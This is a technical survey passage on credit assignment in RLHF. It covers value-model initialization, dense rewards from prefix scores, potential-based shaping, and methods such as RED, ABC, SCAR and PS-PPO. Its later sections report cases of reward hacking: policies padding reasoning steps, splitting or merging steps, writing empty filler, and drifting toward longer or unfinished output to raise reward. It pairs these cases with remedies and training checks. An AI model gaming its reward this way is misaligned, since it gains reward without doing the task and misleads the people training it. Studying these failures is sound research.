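In the results table, VC-PPO scored 48.8% at 16K, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. The gain was mostly in mathematics. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GRPO scored slightly higher, 49.4% to 48.8%.

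Two further ablations varied the settings. With the value model's λ at 1, the policy's λ gave these AIME scores:

| Policy λ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

The other ablation compared 50, 100 and 150 steps of value pretraining. After 100 steps of PPO, the scores were 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the value model overfitted with 150 steps of pretraining.

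The ablation run "without separate λs" has the same AIME and GPQA scores as the run with a policy λ of 1, so it probably used a λ of 1 for both the policy and the value model. If so, it shows that the policy benefits from a lower λ, but not that the value model needs a higher one. Yuan and colleagues write that removing value pretraining hurt performance, but their table has no such run. *VAPO* keeps both changes and reports that its own ablations confirmed that both are needed.

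The best evidence against starting the value model as a plain copy of the reward model is that the collapse in length disappeared after value pretraining. This supports the claim that bad initial values caused the collapse, but it doesn't show how. Developers can still copy the reward model's weights and then pretrain the copy as a value model.

### Why the same start worked for short summaries

Huang and colleagues recommend starting the value model from the reward model. Citing 2023 work by Noukhovitch and colleagues, they write that this can greatly improve the first updates to the policy and reduce how far it drifts from where it began. Their own runs didn't collapse into very short responses, and GPT preferred their best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. These results show that starting from the reward model is workable, but not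 whether it is better than starting from something else.

Both groups used a λ of 0.95, so the setting itself doesn't explain the difference, but its effect depends on the length of the response. In a 53-token summary, the final reward still has a direct weight of about 7% at the first token, so it can correct bad values throughout the response. In a response of several thousand tokens, most tokens get almost none of that correction.

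The source of the reward also differed. Huang and colleagues used the same reward model for the starting values and the final reward, so both were on the same scale. Yuan and colleagues' reward came from a rule that gives 1 or −1, and a reward model's scores may fall far outside that range.

Two other differences may have mattered. Huang and colleagues used a KL penalty, while Yuan and colleagues set theirs to zero. The tasks also differed. A shorter summary can be just as good as a longer one, but a model that stops reasoning early often gets the answer wrong.

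Starting the value model as a copy of the reward model is therefore reasonable when responses are short and that same reward model scores them. For long responses, or when a checker supplies the reward, value pretraining is a sensible precaution. Before the first policy update, a developer can compare the value model's predictions at several positions with the average reward of finished responses. If the predictions are several points too low, the value model isn't ready to be used for policy updates.

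### How well do trained value models judge unfinished text?

A better starting point doesn't guarantee a good value model. In *VinePPO* (2024), Kazemnejad and colleagues tested value models trained during PPO on mathematics. They estimated the true value of each partial solution by averaging the rewards of 256 sampled continuations. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the value model scored the best one highest. For most of training, a 7-billion-parameter model picked the best step little more often than the 20% expected from guessing.

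Explained variance, the standard measure of fit, didn't reveal this. It is the share of the variation in rewards that the predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9. A value model can score well on it just by recognising easy problems. Errors also grew later in the solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the value model memorises common openings and then predicts less accurately on the more varied text that follows.

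VinePPO replaces the value model with sampling. At each reasoning step, the policy generates nine continuations, and their average reward becomes the value estimate. On the MATH dataset, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.8% with PPO to 46.0%. Each training step took up to twice as long for this model, but VinePPO matched PPO's best result in about two-thirds of the time. GRPO, which doesn't estimate values for individual steps, reached only 36.4%, so even PPO's weak value model seems to have been better than no step-level estimates.

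Later work suggests that larger value models don't solve the problem. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, using ten random seeds per size. The average error was similar at every size but varied sharply between seeds. They had adopted VC-PPO's value pretraining and λ = 1 for the value model, but found them insufficient.

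Their alternative is a language model that reasons about the partial solution before rating its chance of success from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the policy's size and its recent average reward. This model predicted values more accurately and led to better results in training, but it has to write out its reasoning for every segment it rates.

### Improving the value model or dropping it

Several projects in 2026 kept the ordinary value model but changed how it trains. Qi and colleagues restrict its predictions to the range of possible rewards. If rewards run from −1 to 1, their formula turns a raw output of −4.87 into −0.87, which greatly limits the damage from a bad start. In a test on 1,460 problems the model could already solve, a λ of 0.99 made training unstable until they added this restriction. They saw no benefit in that test from warming up the value model first, but they still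 warmed it up in their larger experiments.

By contrast, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found it essential to pretrain the value model on much more data. Their method samples one response per prompt, so it has no group average to use as a baseline. They start the value model from the fine-tuned policy model instead of a reward model and update it twice for every policy update. Z.ai used the method to train GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model.

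Venkatraman and colleagues give the value model information that the policy doesn't see, such as the correct answer or other responses to the same prompt. They use λ = 1 for both models, so a wrong value doesn't bias the average update. Training rewards were higher than with an ordinary value model on all four tasks, with the largest gain on Sudoku, where the value model could see the solved grid.

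Whether a value model is worth using depends partly on how much data each update uses. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO with GRPO, which has no value model, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 responses per update, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 or more. For agents working in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at smaller batch sizes. The methods tied at 2,048 responses, where GRPO needed 18% to 29% less computing power.

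PPO lost its advantage soonest when it relied most on the value model's later predictions. Larger batches average out noise, but they can't remove a bias that every response shares. A value model that scores prefixes poorly is therefore especially risky when λ is low, even with plenty of data.

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a checker, where the final reward is reliable. When a learned reward model gives the final reward, it contains errors. *VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good value model is more useful in this case because it can smooth out noise in the rewards. The paper's method trains the value model to filter out this noise, and it outperformed PPO and GRPO in tests that included multi-turn dialogue and model-based rewards.

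## Can changes in the prefix score serve as a dense reward?

A value model spreads a single final reward over the tokens indirectly, through its predictions. A dense reward does so directly, and prefix scores are a cheap source of one. Each token earns the change in score that it brings:

reward(t) = r(x, first t tokens) − r(x, first t − 1 tokens).

*RED* (Li, Li et al., 2024) presents a training method built on this formula. Its example is a question about whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The answer begins with "Yes" and scores 0.8. Ordinary PPO assigns the 0.8 to the EOS token and nothing to "Yes", the word that answers the question. With RED, "Yes" gets the largest share.

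If we add up these rewards over a response, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes, leaving only the two ends:

total = r(x, whole response) − r(x, no response).

The last term, the score of the bare prompt, is the same for every response to that prompt, so it doesn't affect which response earns the most reward.

### How much of the signal cancels

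The word-by-word scores that Lambert published in Interconnects show how large the intermediate rewards can be. After the first word, "I", the changes are:

love (−0.192) to (+1.022) walk (−2.559) the (+0.561) dog (+2.129) , (−0.686) what (−1.820) do (+1.456) you (+1.122) like (−1.198) ? (+0.119)

The changes in the prefix score sum to −0.046, which is the last score minus the first. Their absolute values sum to 12.864, about 280 times the size of the net change, so the positive and negative rewards within the sentence almost entirely cancel.

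Because the changes in score cancel, a detour that raises the score and then lowers it again earns no net reward. If each good step earned a separate reward instead, a policy might be able to collect that reward repeatedly. But the cancellation only works if the training algorithm uses the whole sum.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Reward shaping adds rewards to speed up learning, but poorly chosen ones can teach the wrong behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential shaping, the part of the reward that comparisons of whole responses leave undetermined, doesn't change which policy is best. At each step it adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where the function Φ is called the potential. They also proved that any other added reward might change which policy is best, unless we know more about the task.

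The guarantee holds only if the potential depends solely on the state, which here means the prompt and the text so far. The shaping term must also use the same discount γ as the learning algorithm, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) notes. When γ is 1, as is usual in RLHF, the potential must also have the same value, normally zero, after every finished response.

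Changes in the prefix score meet these conditions. Let the potential Φ be the prefix score while the response is unfinished and zero once it ends. The reward for each token before the last is then the change in score. The reward for the last token is the final reward minus Φ(previous prefix), which is also the change in score because the final reward is the score of the complete response. The scheme is therefore ordinary RLHF plus potential-based shaping.

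The best policy would stay the same even if each prefix's score were a fixed random number, so the theorem is no evidence that the scores help.

Li and colleagues also prove that shaping leaves the exact advantage of every token unchanged, because it lowers the value of a state and the value of each possible next token by the same amount, Φ. They present this as compatible with faster learning. But if PPO used the exact advantages, it would make the same updates with or without shaping, so any gain or harm must come from errors in the advantage estimates.

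### The scores become part of the value estimate

Suppose U(t) is the value model's prediction just before token t when it trains on the dense rewards, and Φ(t) is the prefix score at that point. With γ = 1, the δ in the GAE formula is

δ(t) = R(t) + Φ(t+1) − Φ(t) + U(t+1) − U(t).

Regrouping the terms gives the δ of ordinary PPO with a value model that predicts U + Φ. So, for any λ, rewarding changes in the prefix score is the same as adding the prefix scores to the value model's predictions.

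If U starts near zero, the first update is the same as in ordinary PPO with a value model copied from the reward model. That kind of initialization preceded the collapse in long reasoning. If the developer also copies the reward model into U, the prefix scores count twice.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved the general result for methods that learn Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking an action in a given state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains it with two learners. One receives the shaping rewards, while the other instead starts with Q-values that are higher by Φ. Given the same experience, both make the same updates and choose each action with the same probability.

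So shaping can't do better than good initial Q-values in that setting. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the true optimal values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid and found that learning speed still depended on the initial Q-values.

If the value model is a neural network, the equivalence weakens after the first update. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for it unrealistically strict. A value model copied from the reward model can unlearn the reward model's errors, but dense rewards keep those errors, so the value model has to learn equal and opposite errors to cancel them. In Lambert's sentence, it would have to predict a remaining reward of −0.88 just before "walk" and 1.68 one word later.

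### Where erratic scores mislead PPO

If the value model can't follow such jumps, they end up in the advantages. The table uses 1.298 as the final score of Lambert's sentence and zero for every value prediction.

| Word | Score before it | Advantage, λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 2.174 | −0.88 | −0.98 | −2.56 |
| the | −0.385 | 1.68 | 1.66 | 0.56 |
| what | 1.619 | −0.32 | −0.35 | −1.82 |
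| you | 1.255 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.12 |

At λ = 0, "you" gets 1.12 points of credit for a rise that the next word reverses. At λ = 1, the later fall counts in full, so "you" gets almost no credit. A λ of 0.95 nearly cancels the credit here only because the sentence is short. If a token raises the score by 2 points, its credit is 0.45 points when the score falls back five tokens later and 1.99 when it falls back 100 tokens later.

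Setting λ to 1 removes this bias but leaves the noise that any inaccurate value model adds. The word "the" gets a large positive advantage only because the score before it happened to be low. These offsets average out over many continuations of one prefix, but a training run rarely samples the same long prefix twice.

Algorithms that use only one number per response avoid the problem but gain nothing from dense rewards. In GRPO, the dense rewards for a response add up to its final score minus the prompt's score. The prompt's score is the same for the whole group, so it cancels when the group mean is subtracted, and the advantages are the same as those from the final score alone. Dense rewards make a difference only if the code sums them from each token onwards.

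### When the length limit cuts the response

Truncation breaks the scheme because the changes then sum to the score of an incomplete response, which the reward model wasn't trained to give. If the length limit cut Lambert's sentence after "you", the changes would sum to 1.033 instead of −0.046, and the fragment would get a higher reward than the finished question. The shaping theorem still applies, but it preserves the best policy for the wrong objective, which rewards fragments with whatever score the reward model returns.

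The remedy is to replace the last prefix score with a fixed score. If that score is −10, the token "you" gets a reward of −10 − 1.255 = −11.255, and the total reward is the same as under the EOS trick, apart from the prompt's score. But with λ = 0.95, a penalty on the last token barely affects a token 100 places earlier, which keeps the credit it got from nearby prefix scores. The pseudocode for RED looks up the position of the end marker and has no branch for responses without one, so a developer has to add the fixed-score rule.

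### Redistribution from prefix scores

RED needs no extra training. The code mixes the prefix-score differences with the ordinary final reward in a proportion the developer chooses. Putting full weight on the differences worked best in most of the tests.

Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with λ = 0.95. On Nectar, a set of chat prompts with ranked responses, the original LLaMA's test reward was 1.46 with PPO and 3.48 with RED. GPT-4 preferred RED's outputs in 33.0% of comparisons and PPO's in 19.5%, with ties in the rest. On Reddit summaries, the same model's reward was almost the same with PPO (0.218) and RED (0.222), and RED won 51.5% of comparisons to PPO's 43.5%.

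Two further tests suggest that accurate credit is not the main source of the gain. In one, Li and colleagues added random noise to each token's reward, as large as the spread of rewards within the response, then adjusted the last token's reward to correct the total. RED still beat ordinary PPO. In the other, they distributed the prompt's score evenly over the tokens so that the total matched the final score. In theory, this small change shouldn't affect which policy is best, but the test reward fell from 3.48 to 2.77. The drop must come from how training unfolds or from variation between runs.

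They also asked 20 people whether the token rewards looked reasonable, and the answer was yes for 97% of responses. The question covered only the most important words, and the 97% is hard to interpret without shuffled rewards for comparison.

### Redistribution from attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid scoring fragments. When a transformer computes the hidden state at the last token, it takes a weighted average of information from all positions, and these attention weights indicate how much each position contributes. The method, attention-based credit (ABC), works as follows:

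1. Score the complete response as usual.
2. Take the attention weights from the last token in the reward model's final layer and average them over the attention heads.
3. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1 over the response.
4. Pay each token its weight times the final score.

Adding token rewards to the full final reward would double the total, so Chan and colleagues usually mix the two in proportions that keep the total constant. The weights that divide the reward among tokens are never negative, so even a harmful phrase gets a positive reward in a response that scores well.

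When training GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, ABC reached ordinary PPO's best reward in fewer than half the steps. In single-turn dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter model, ABC's average reward during training was 6.55, against 5.78 for ordinary PPO. AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic judge, chose ABC's responses 69% of the time.

However, a baseline that gave every token an equal share of the final score, with no information about which tokens mattered, reached 6.44 in the dialogue test. It also stayed stable on long movie reviews, where ordinary PPO often failed. In these two tests, most of the benefit seems to come from giving reward earlier, and little from the attention weights.

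### Redistribution from Shapley values

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a response's score among its pieces, such as words, phrases or sentences, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The code scores versions of the response with some pieces blanked out. A piece's Shapley value is the average change in score when it is added, over every order in which the pieces could be added.

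Suppose a response has two pieces, A and B. A alone scores 1, B alone scores −0.5, both together score 2, and an empty response scores 0. A adds 1 if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.75. B adds −0.5 or 1, so its value is 0.25. The two values sum to the final score of 2. Prefix-score differences use only the order in which the policy wrote the pieces. If it wrote A first, each piece gets 1.

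SCAR thus keeps the total, but it depends more heavily on scores for incomplete text than RED does. The reward model has to score responses with gaps in them, which almost never appear in its training data. Cao and colleagues list the assumption that it can do so among the method's limitations. Zhang, one of those colleagues, argues in a later proposal, *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025), that earlier methods were inaccurate because they scored partial sequences outside the reward model's training distribution, an objection that also applies to SCAR.

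Computing exact Shapley values requires a score for every subset of pieces, which is 1,024 scores for ten pieces. Cao and colleagues use an approximation whose computation grows with the square of the number of pieces. For Reddit summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours when the pieces were single tokens and 7 when they were phrases, and both reached similar reward.

SCAR reached higher test rewards than ordinary PPO on all three tasks: 9.27 against 6.86 on movie reviews, 4.35 against 1.60 on summaries, and 7.31 against 6.93 on dialogue. Language-model judges preferred its summaries 61% of the time and its dialogue responses 56% of the time.

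### Keeping the total is not enough

Both papers present proofs that their rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Chan and colleagues use a potential built from the final score and the attention weights. The theorem requires a potential that is a function of the prefix, but with sampled text this one isn't, because the final score and attention weights depend on how the response ends. Cao and colleagues also argue that if every complete response earns the same total reward as before, so does every policy.

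That argument is correct about the objective but doesn't cover PPO's updates. PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onwards, on the assumption that it can't affect earlier tokens' rewards. That assumption fails when the code divides up the final score after the response is complete, because a later token can then change the rewards given to earlier ones.

Under the even split, for example, a policy at its tenth token might be able to stop with a response that scores 2, or write ten more tokens and score 1. If it stops, the reward for the tenth token is a tenth of 2, or 0.2. If it continues, the total reward for tokens 10 to 20 is eleven twentieths of 1, or 0.55. Even with λ = 1, PPO favours the longer, worse response, because stopping assigns more of the reward to tokens that have already been written.

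ABC and SCAR can fail in the same way, though keeping part of the reward at the end of the response reduces the effect. RED cannot fail this way because each of its rewards depends only on the text up to that token. The movie-review runs kept response length within a narrow range, so they were unlikely to reveal a preference for longer text.

### Updating early tokens without a dense reward

Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, start from the observation that the outcome of a response is often clear before it ends. They cut solutions to MATH-500 problems partway and sampled 32 continuations from each cut to estimate the chance of success. Among a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's correct solutions, 83% already had at least an 80% estimated chance of success at the halfway point, and 93% did by three-quarters of the way.

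PS-PPO keeps a single reward at the end of the complete response and gives every token the same advantage, as GRPO does. It saves computation in the update:

1. For each response, draw a random cut-off position.
2. Update the policy only on the tokens up to that position.
3. Divide each token's contribution by the probability that the cut-off would include it.

A token that the update includes a quarter of the time gets four times the weight when it appears, so its average contribution is unchanged. Although most of the computation goes to early tokens, this weighting keeps credit from shifting toward them. The code sets the probabilities so that more of a fixed budget goes to tokens where the final reward is still uncertain and the gradients are likely to be large. The method never uses a reward model to score an incomplete response.

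With responses of up to 1,024 tokens and an average of 128 in each update, PS-PPO shortened the update stage by 33% to 45%, at about the same accuracy as the best alternatives. At 4,096 tokens, its updates were 3.3 times as fast as *DAPO*'s. These figures exclude the time spent generating responses.

The method also works with learned reward models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with it on two text-generation tasks earned an average reward of 7.85, slightly below the 8.13 for *DAPO*, but training took 4.4 hours instead of 11.3.

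### Speed and final quality

| Method | Scores incomplete text? | Keeps the total? |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Yes, every prefix | Yes, apart from the prompt's score |
| ABC | No | Yes, when mixed with the final reward |
| SCAR | Yes, responses with gaps | Yes |
| PS-PPO | No | Yes, one reward at the end |

The evidence for faster learning is fairly consistent. RED, ABC and SCAR all raised the reward in fewer steps than ordinary PPO in their own papers' main tests. But fewer steps don't always mean less computation. Token-level SCAR gained less reward per GPU-hour than ABC. Phrase-level SCAR gained more, but that comparison used one run of each method.

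Claims about final quality need more caution. If the best policy is the same, a higher final reward means that ordinary PPO did not reach it, possibly because of its settings. Results for the baselines also differ between papers. ABC beat ordinary PPO in Chan and colleagues' tests but did worse in RED's test on Nectar, where LLaMA's reward was −0.43 with ABC and 1.46 with ordinary PPO. Cao and colleagues had trouble reproducing the ABC summarisation results and switched to other code. In their dialogue test, the even split scored lower than ordinary PPO at the end of training (6.17 against 6.93), although Chan and colleagues, using the same reward model, had found it better on average during training.

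The gains were also smaller when measured by judges than by reward models. With Llama 3 on Nectar, RED raised the reward from 3.97 to 5.63. Against the supervised model, RED won more often than PPO did (44.5% vs. 38.0%) but also lost more often (31.5% vs. 25.5%). RED moved the policy further from its starting point early in training, so some of its extra reward may come from larger updates. In a test that scored helpfulness and harm separately, adding RED to an algorithm with no value model raised helpfulness from 1.33 to 2.27 but also raised harm from 0.85 to 2.05.

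The most direct test of density uses a reward other than changes in the prefix score. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite a response as the preferred one, and scored each token by whether it matched the rewrite. They gave these scores as reward either token by token or as a single sum at the end. The difference was small on dialogue summaries, where a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate over the supervised model was 81% with token-by-token rewards and 78% with the sum. In conversations about unsafe requests, the token-by-token version had a win rate of 81% on safety, compared with 64% for the sum, and it lost much less helpfulness to blanket refusals.

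Dense rewards can help a lot when the token scores are informative. For ordinary prefix scores, the fair baseline is to split the same final reward evenly across tokens, which takes almost no extra computation and has sometimes done almost as well as a more elaborate method.

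## Can a policy exploit the scores of unfinished text?

Reinforcement learning makes any text that earns reward more likely, including text that earns it by mistake. When a policy raises its reward without getting better at the task, researchers call it reward hacking. A policy can exploit a mistaken prefix score only if the code uses that score as reward, so the risk depends on how the code assigns reward. If the code does use prefix scores, they seem easy to exploit because the reward model's training loss barely constrains them.

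The word-by-word scores in Interconnects show how much the rule matters. The table gives the total reward for the finished question, "I love to walk the dog, what do you like?", and for the same text cut off after "you", where the score peaks.

| Payment rule | Finished question | Cut off after "you" | How a policy could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score, or −10 without an ending | 1.298 | −10 | Not through prefix scores |
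| Score of the text as it stands | 1.298 | 2.377 | By not ending |
| Sum of all prefix scores | 14.293 | 11.816 | By writing more |
| Sum of score changes | −0.046 | 1.033 | By reaching the limit at a peak |

Under the first rule, the code never uses a prefix score as the reward. The policy can still exploit flaws in the scores of finished responses, and bad prefix scores can still distort training through the value model.

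Under the second rule, the policy gains whenever a fragment scores higher than the finished response. This is most likely to happen consistently when scores rise with length.

The prefix scores of the finished question add up to 11 times its final score, or about 1.19 per word. Whether this sum favours long or short text depends on the zero point of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves arbitrary. Subtracting 2 from every score leaves all the rankings unchanged, but the finished question now totals −9.707 and the single word "I" totals −0.656, so the sum favours the shortest possible response.

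With score changes, a rise in the middle of a response cancels out by the end, unless the response stops at a peak.

A policy may or may not learn to exploit these incentives. Most evidence that policies do comes from process reward models in mathematics.

### Earning more by writing more steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with PPO. Each reasoning step earned its process reward score, which was at most 1, and a correct final answer earned 5. Six steps scoring 0.9 each therefore earned 5.4, more than a correct answer did.

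The policy solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems before training and 30.6% after training on correctness alone. When the step scores were added to the reward, it solved 11.2% after one epoch, and its responses became much longer. In one example, where the task was to find the tenth term of a number sequence, the policy began with generic steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored above 0.9, and later wrote steps consisting of an emoji or a single word. The process reward model gave those late steps only 0.12 to 0.20, but each one still added to the total. The total reached 146.42, so the response must have had more than 140 steps.

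Gao and colleagues also padded correct solutions by hand. Appending nonsense steps or repeating a middle step raised the summed reward well above that of the original solution. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step didn't prevent this. When they repeated the last sentence often enough, the padded solution also scored higher than the original under a length penalty or when they normalised the reward by length.

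*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and a process reward model trained on human labels. Training on summed step rewards collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The policy had learned to write out its thinking without solving the problem, because thinking steps scored higher than attempts at a solution. Adding an answer checker for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

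### Limiting what extra steps can earn

Gao and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, Clip, pays each step

min(score − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.5, a step that scores 0.95 earns nothing and a nonsense step that scores 0.13 earns −0.37. Extra steps can then never raise the total.

The second method, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step receives only the reward for correctness. The process rewards therefore add up to the first step's score, however many steps follow.

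Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current step's, whereas the dense rewards in RED subtract the old score from the new one. Delta's total reward from any step onwards is therefore that step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer. PPO still encourages steps that score well, but a step no longer gets credit for a long series of later steps. Each step's reward depends on a step that the policy hasn't written yet, so Delta is not potential-based shaping, and the guarantee that the best policy stays the same doesn't apply.

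| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 30.58% |
| With raw step scores (after 1 epoch) | 11.16% |
| With Clip | 30.30% |
| With Delta | 30.68% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

Both remedies removed the damage, but even combined they gained less than a point over rewarding correctness alone in this test. Normalising the step scores only delayed the problem, with accuracy falling from 29.66% after two epochs to 12.36% after five.

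Cheng and colleagues instead value a solution by its worst step. Suppose three steps score 0.8, 0.7 and −0.5. Adding two more thinking steps at 0.8 each would raise the sum from 1.0 to 2.6 but leave the minimum at −0.5. The code approximates the minimum by giving the lowest-scoring steps nearly all the weight, so steps after the worst one receive almost no reward.

With this change, training stayed stable for 200 steps, and the best saved model averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training with an answer checker. But around step 270, the process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. All runs that relied on the process reward model alone eventually failed this way.

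This time the policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues trace this to the causal design of the process reward model, which can't use later text to score a step. "Thank you." therefore gets the same score whether a solution follows or the response ends there. Of all the cases here, this one comes closest to exploiting a prefix score, because the text is harmless as an opening but worthless as a complete answer. The minimum rule may have contributed to these short responses, since another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Providing correct answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%.

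### Splitting and merging steps

When the reward depends on steps, the policy can also change what counts as a step. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a process reward model only to find the first wrong step in a failed solution. Every token before that step gets a credit of 0.5, while every token in a correct solution gets 1. The aim is to preserve good openings. Of 3,000 failed solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error.

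The code recognises steps by the labels "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, which the policy writes itself. Suppose a 100-token step contains an error at token 75. It earns no credit as a single step. If the policy labels the same text as ten steps of 10 tokens each, the error falls in the eighth step, and the first 70 tokens earn credit.

The policy did start writing many more steps. On one algebra problem, a model trained this way used 26 steps to reach the right answer, while a model trained with the repaired rule used 4. For a prompt of n tokens, the repaired rule gives no credit to the last n tokens before the error. With a 60-token prompt, only 10 of the 70 tokens in the example would still earn credit.

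Shortening the rewarded prefix greatly reduced the number of steps and raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 34.4% to 35.4%. Ordinary GRPO, which has no prefix reward, reached 33.7%, so the policy that exploited the rule by inflating its step count was still slightly more accurate than the baseline. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the fix still depends on the step labels. A policy could presumably split its earlier steps as well.

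*ScalePRM* (2025) describes policies that manipulated steps in both directions. One reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps marked correct and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. If one of four steps is wrong, the share is 75%, but splitting the three correct steps into nine raises it to 90%. The policy trained on this reward broke simple operations into many small steps. Its training reward rose steadily, but its test accuracy was the lowest among the four reward designs.

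Another design divided each step's reward by the number of steps. A correct step then received 0.1 in a ten-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution, and the code compared individual steps across solutions. Without an added penalty, the policy put its whole solution into a single step. Both runs used the same process reward model, so the difference in the policy's behavior seems to have come from the rule for assigning rewards to steps.

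### When score changes don't cancel

In *From Correctness to Utility*, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) compared three models for scoring partial solutions, or prefixes. A process reward model (PRM) judges whether steps are correct, a process Q-value model (PQM) estimates the value of each prefix, and their own prefix utility model (PUM) learns how much a prefix helps. To train the PUM, they had six small language models attempt each problem with and without the prefix, and measured the change in success rate.

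They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy with each scorer, both alone and combined with an answer checker. With PUM and PQM, the reward for each segment of a response was the resulting change in score. With the PRM, the reward for each step was its score minus 0.5.

| Scorer | Accuracy, scorer only | Accuracy, with answer checker |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.21% |
| PRM | 47.89% | 53.55% |
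| PQM | 48.78% | 49.22% |
| PUM | 57.21% | 58.09% |

When the PRM or PQM was the only reward, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. The policy wrote longer responses that kept earning high process scores. Training with PUM remained stable.

PQM failed even though score changes should cancel over a response, because the code used each segment's own change as its entire advantage. This is like setting λ to 0 in GAE, so a segment kept its credit even if the score fell again later.

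This probably made PQM easier to exploit, but it can't be the whole explanation, because PUM used the same rule and did not collapse. PUM's scores must have been harder to exploit. Its training included comparisons between prefixes of nearly equal length from different solutions, which makes length less useful as a shortcut. PQM learned from the same pool of prefixes but with a different target, so comparing the two models doesn't separate the effect of length matching from the effect of measuring how much a prefix helps.

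### Earning more by not ending

The closest documented case of a policy getting a higher reward by not ending its output comes from video search. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter language model at TikTok that rewrites users' search queries. A learned relevance model sets the reward by scoring how well a rewritten query matches videos that users clicked on compared with videos they ignored.

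The original reward had no penalty for rewrites that hit the length limit. As the developers kept retraining the system, its rewrites became wordier, and the reward metrics alone would have counted this as continued improvement. The developers caught it because they also tracked length and the share of rewrites that ended with an EOS token. They then changed the reward to

base reward × min(target length / length, 1)^λ × β (only if cut off),

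where λ here is a small exponent that sets the strength of the length penalty, and β is a factor below 1. The base reward is never negative, so multiplying it by a number below 1 always works as a penalty, which isn't true of ordinary reward model scores.

The case shows that scoring truncated text as it stands can hide a drift towards longer output, but not that a missing ending raised the score. A search query doesn't need an ending in the way an answer does, so the extra words may have raised the score instead. The scorer was also not a preference reward model, and training used preference pairs instead of PPO.

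With a preference reward model, a policy's gain from running on would depend partly on how the reward model treats length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on grade-school mathematics. Each model compared an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded to 477 words. An older DeBERTa model favoured the padded answers, while several newer models penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer over a padded correct one. These responses were complete, but the results suggest that the same reward rule could encourage long text with one reward model and discourage it with another.

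There seems to be no published experiment in which a policy learned to exploit the prefix scores of a sequence-level preference model. It is plausible that one could, since Lambert's example shows that a fragment can outscore the finished text, and Li and colleagues found a reward model whose scores rose with length. But the reward models of Huang and colleagues mostly gave unfinished summaries negative scores, which would discourage a policy from leaving them unfinished. For ordinary RLHF, this kind of exploitation is still only inferred from the scores and from what happened with process reward models.

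### Checks during training

The simplest way for a developer to test for this is to track the share of responses without an EOS token, separately for high-reward and low-reward responses. In one run by Cheng and colleagues that combined process rewards with an answer checker, no correct response reached the length limit until step 361. The policy then began to produce long, repetitive responses that the checker accepted, and training collapsed at step 365. A check every 50 steps could have missed the warning, so the code should log this share at every step.

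The second check compares the average reward of finished and truncated responses to the same prompt. Comparing averages across all prompts can mislead, because hard prompts may produce both more truncation and lower rewards. If truncated responses score as high as finished ones, the reward doesn't encourage the policy to finish. The comparison also shows when a fixed score meant to penalize truncated responses is too high to do so.

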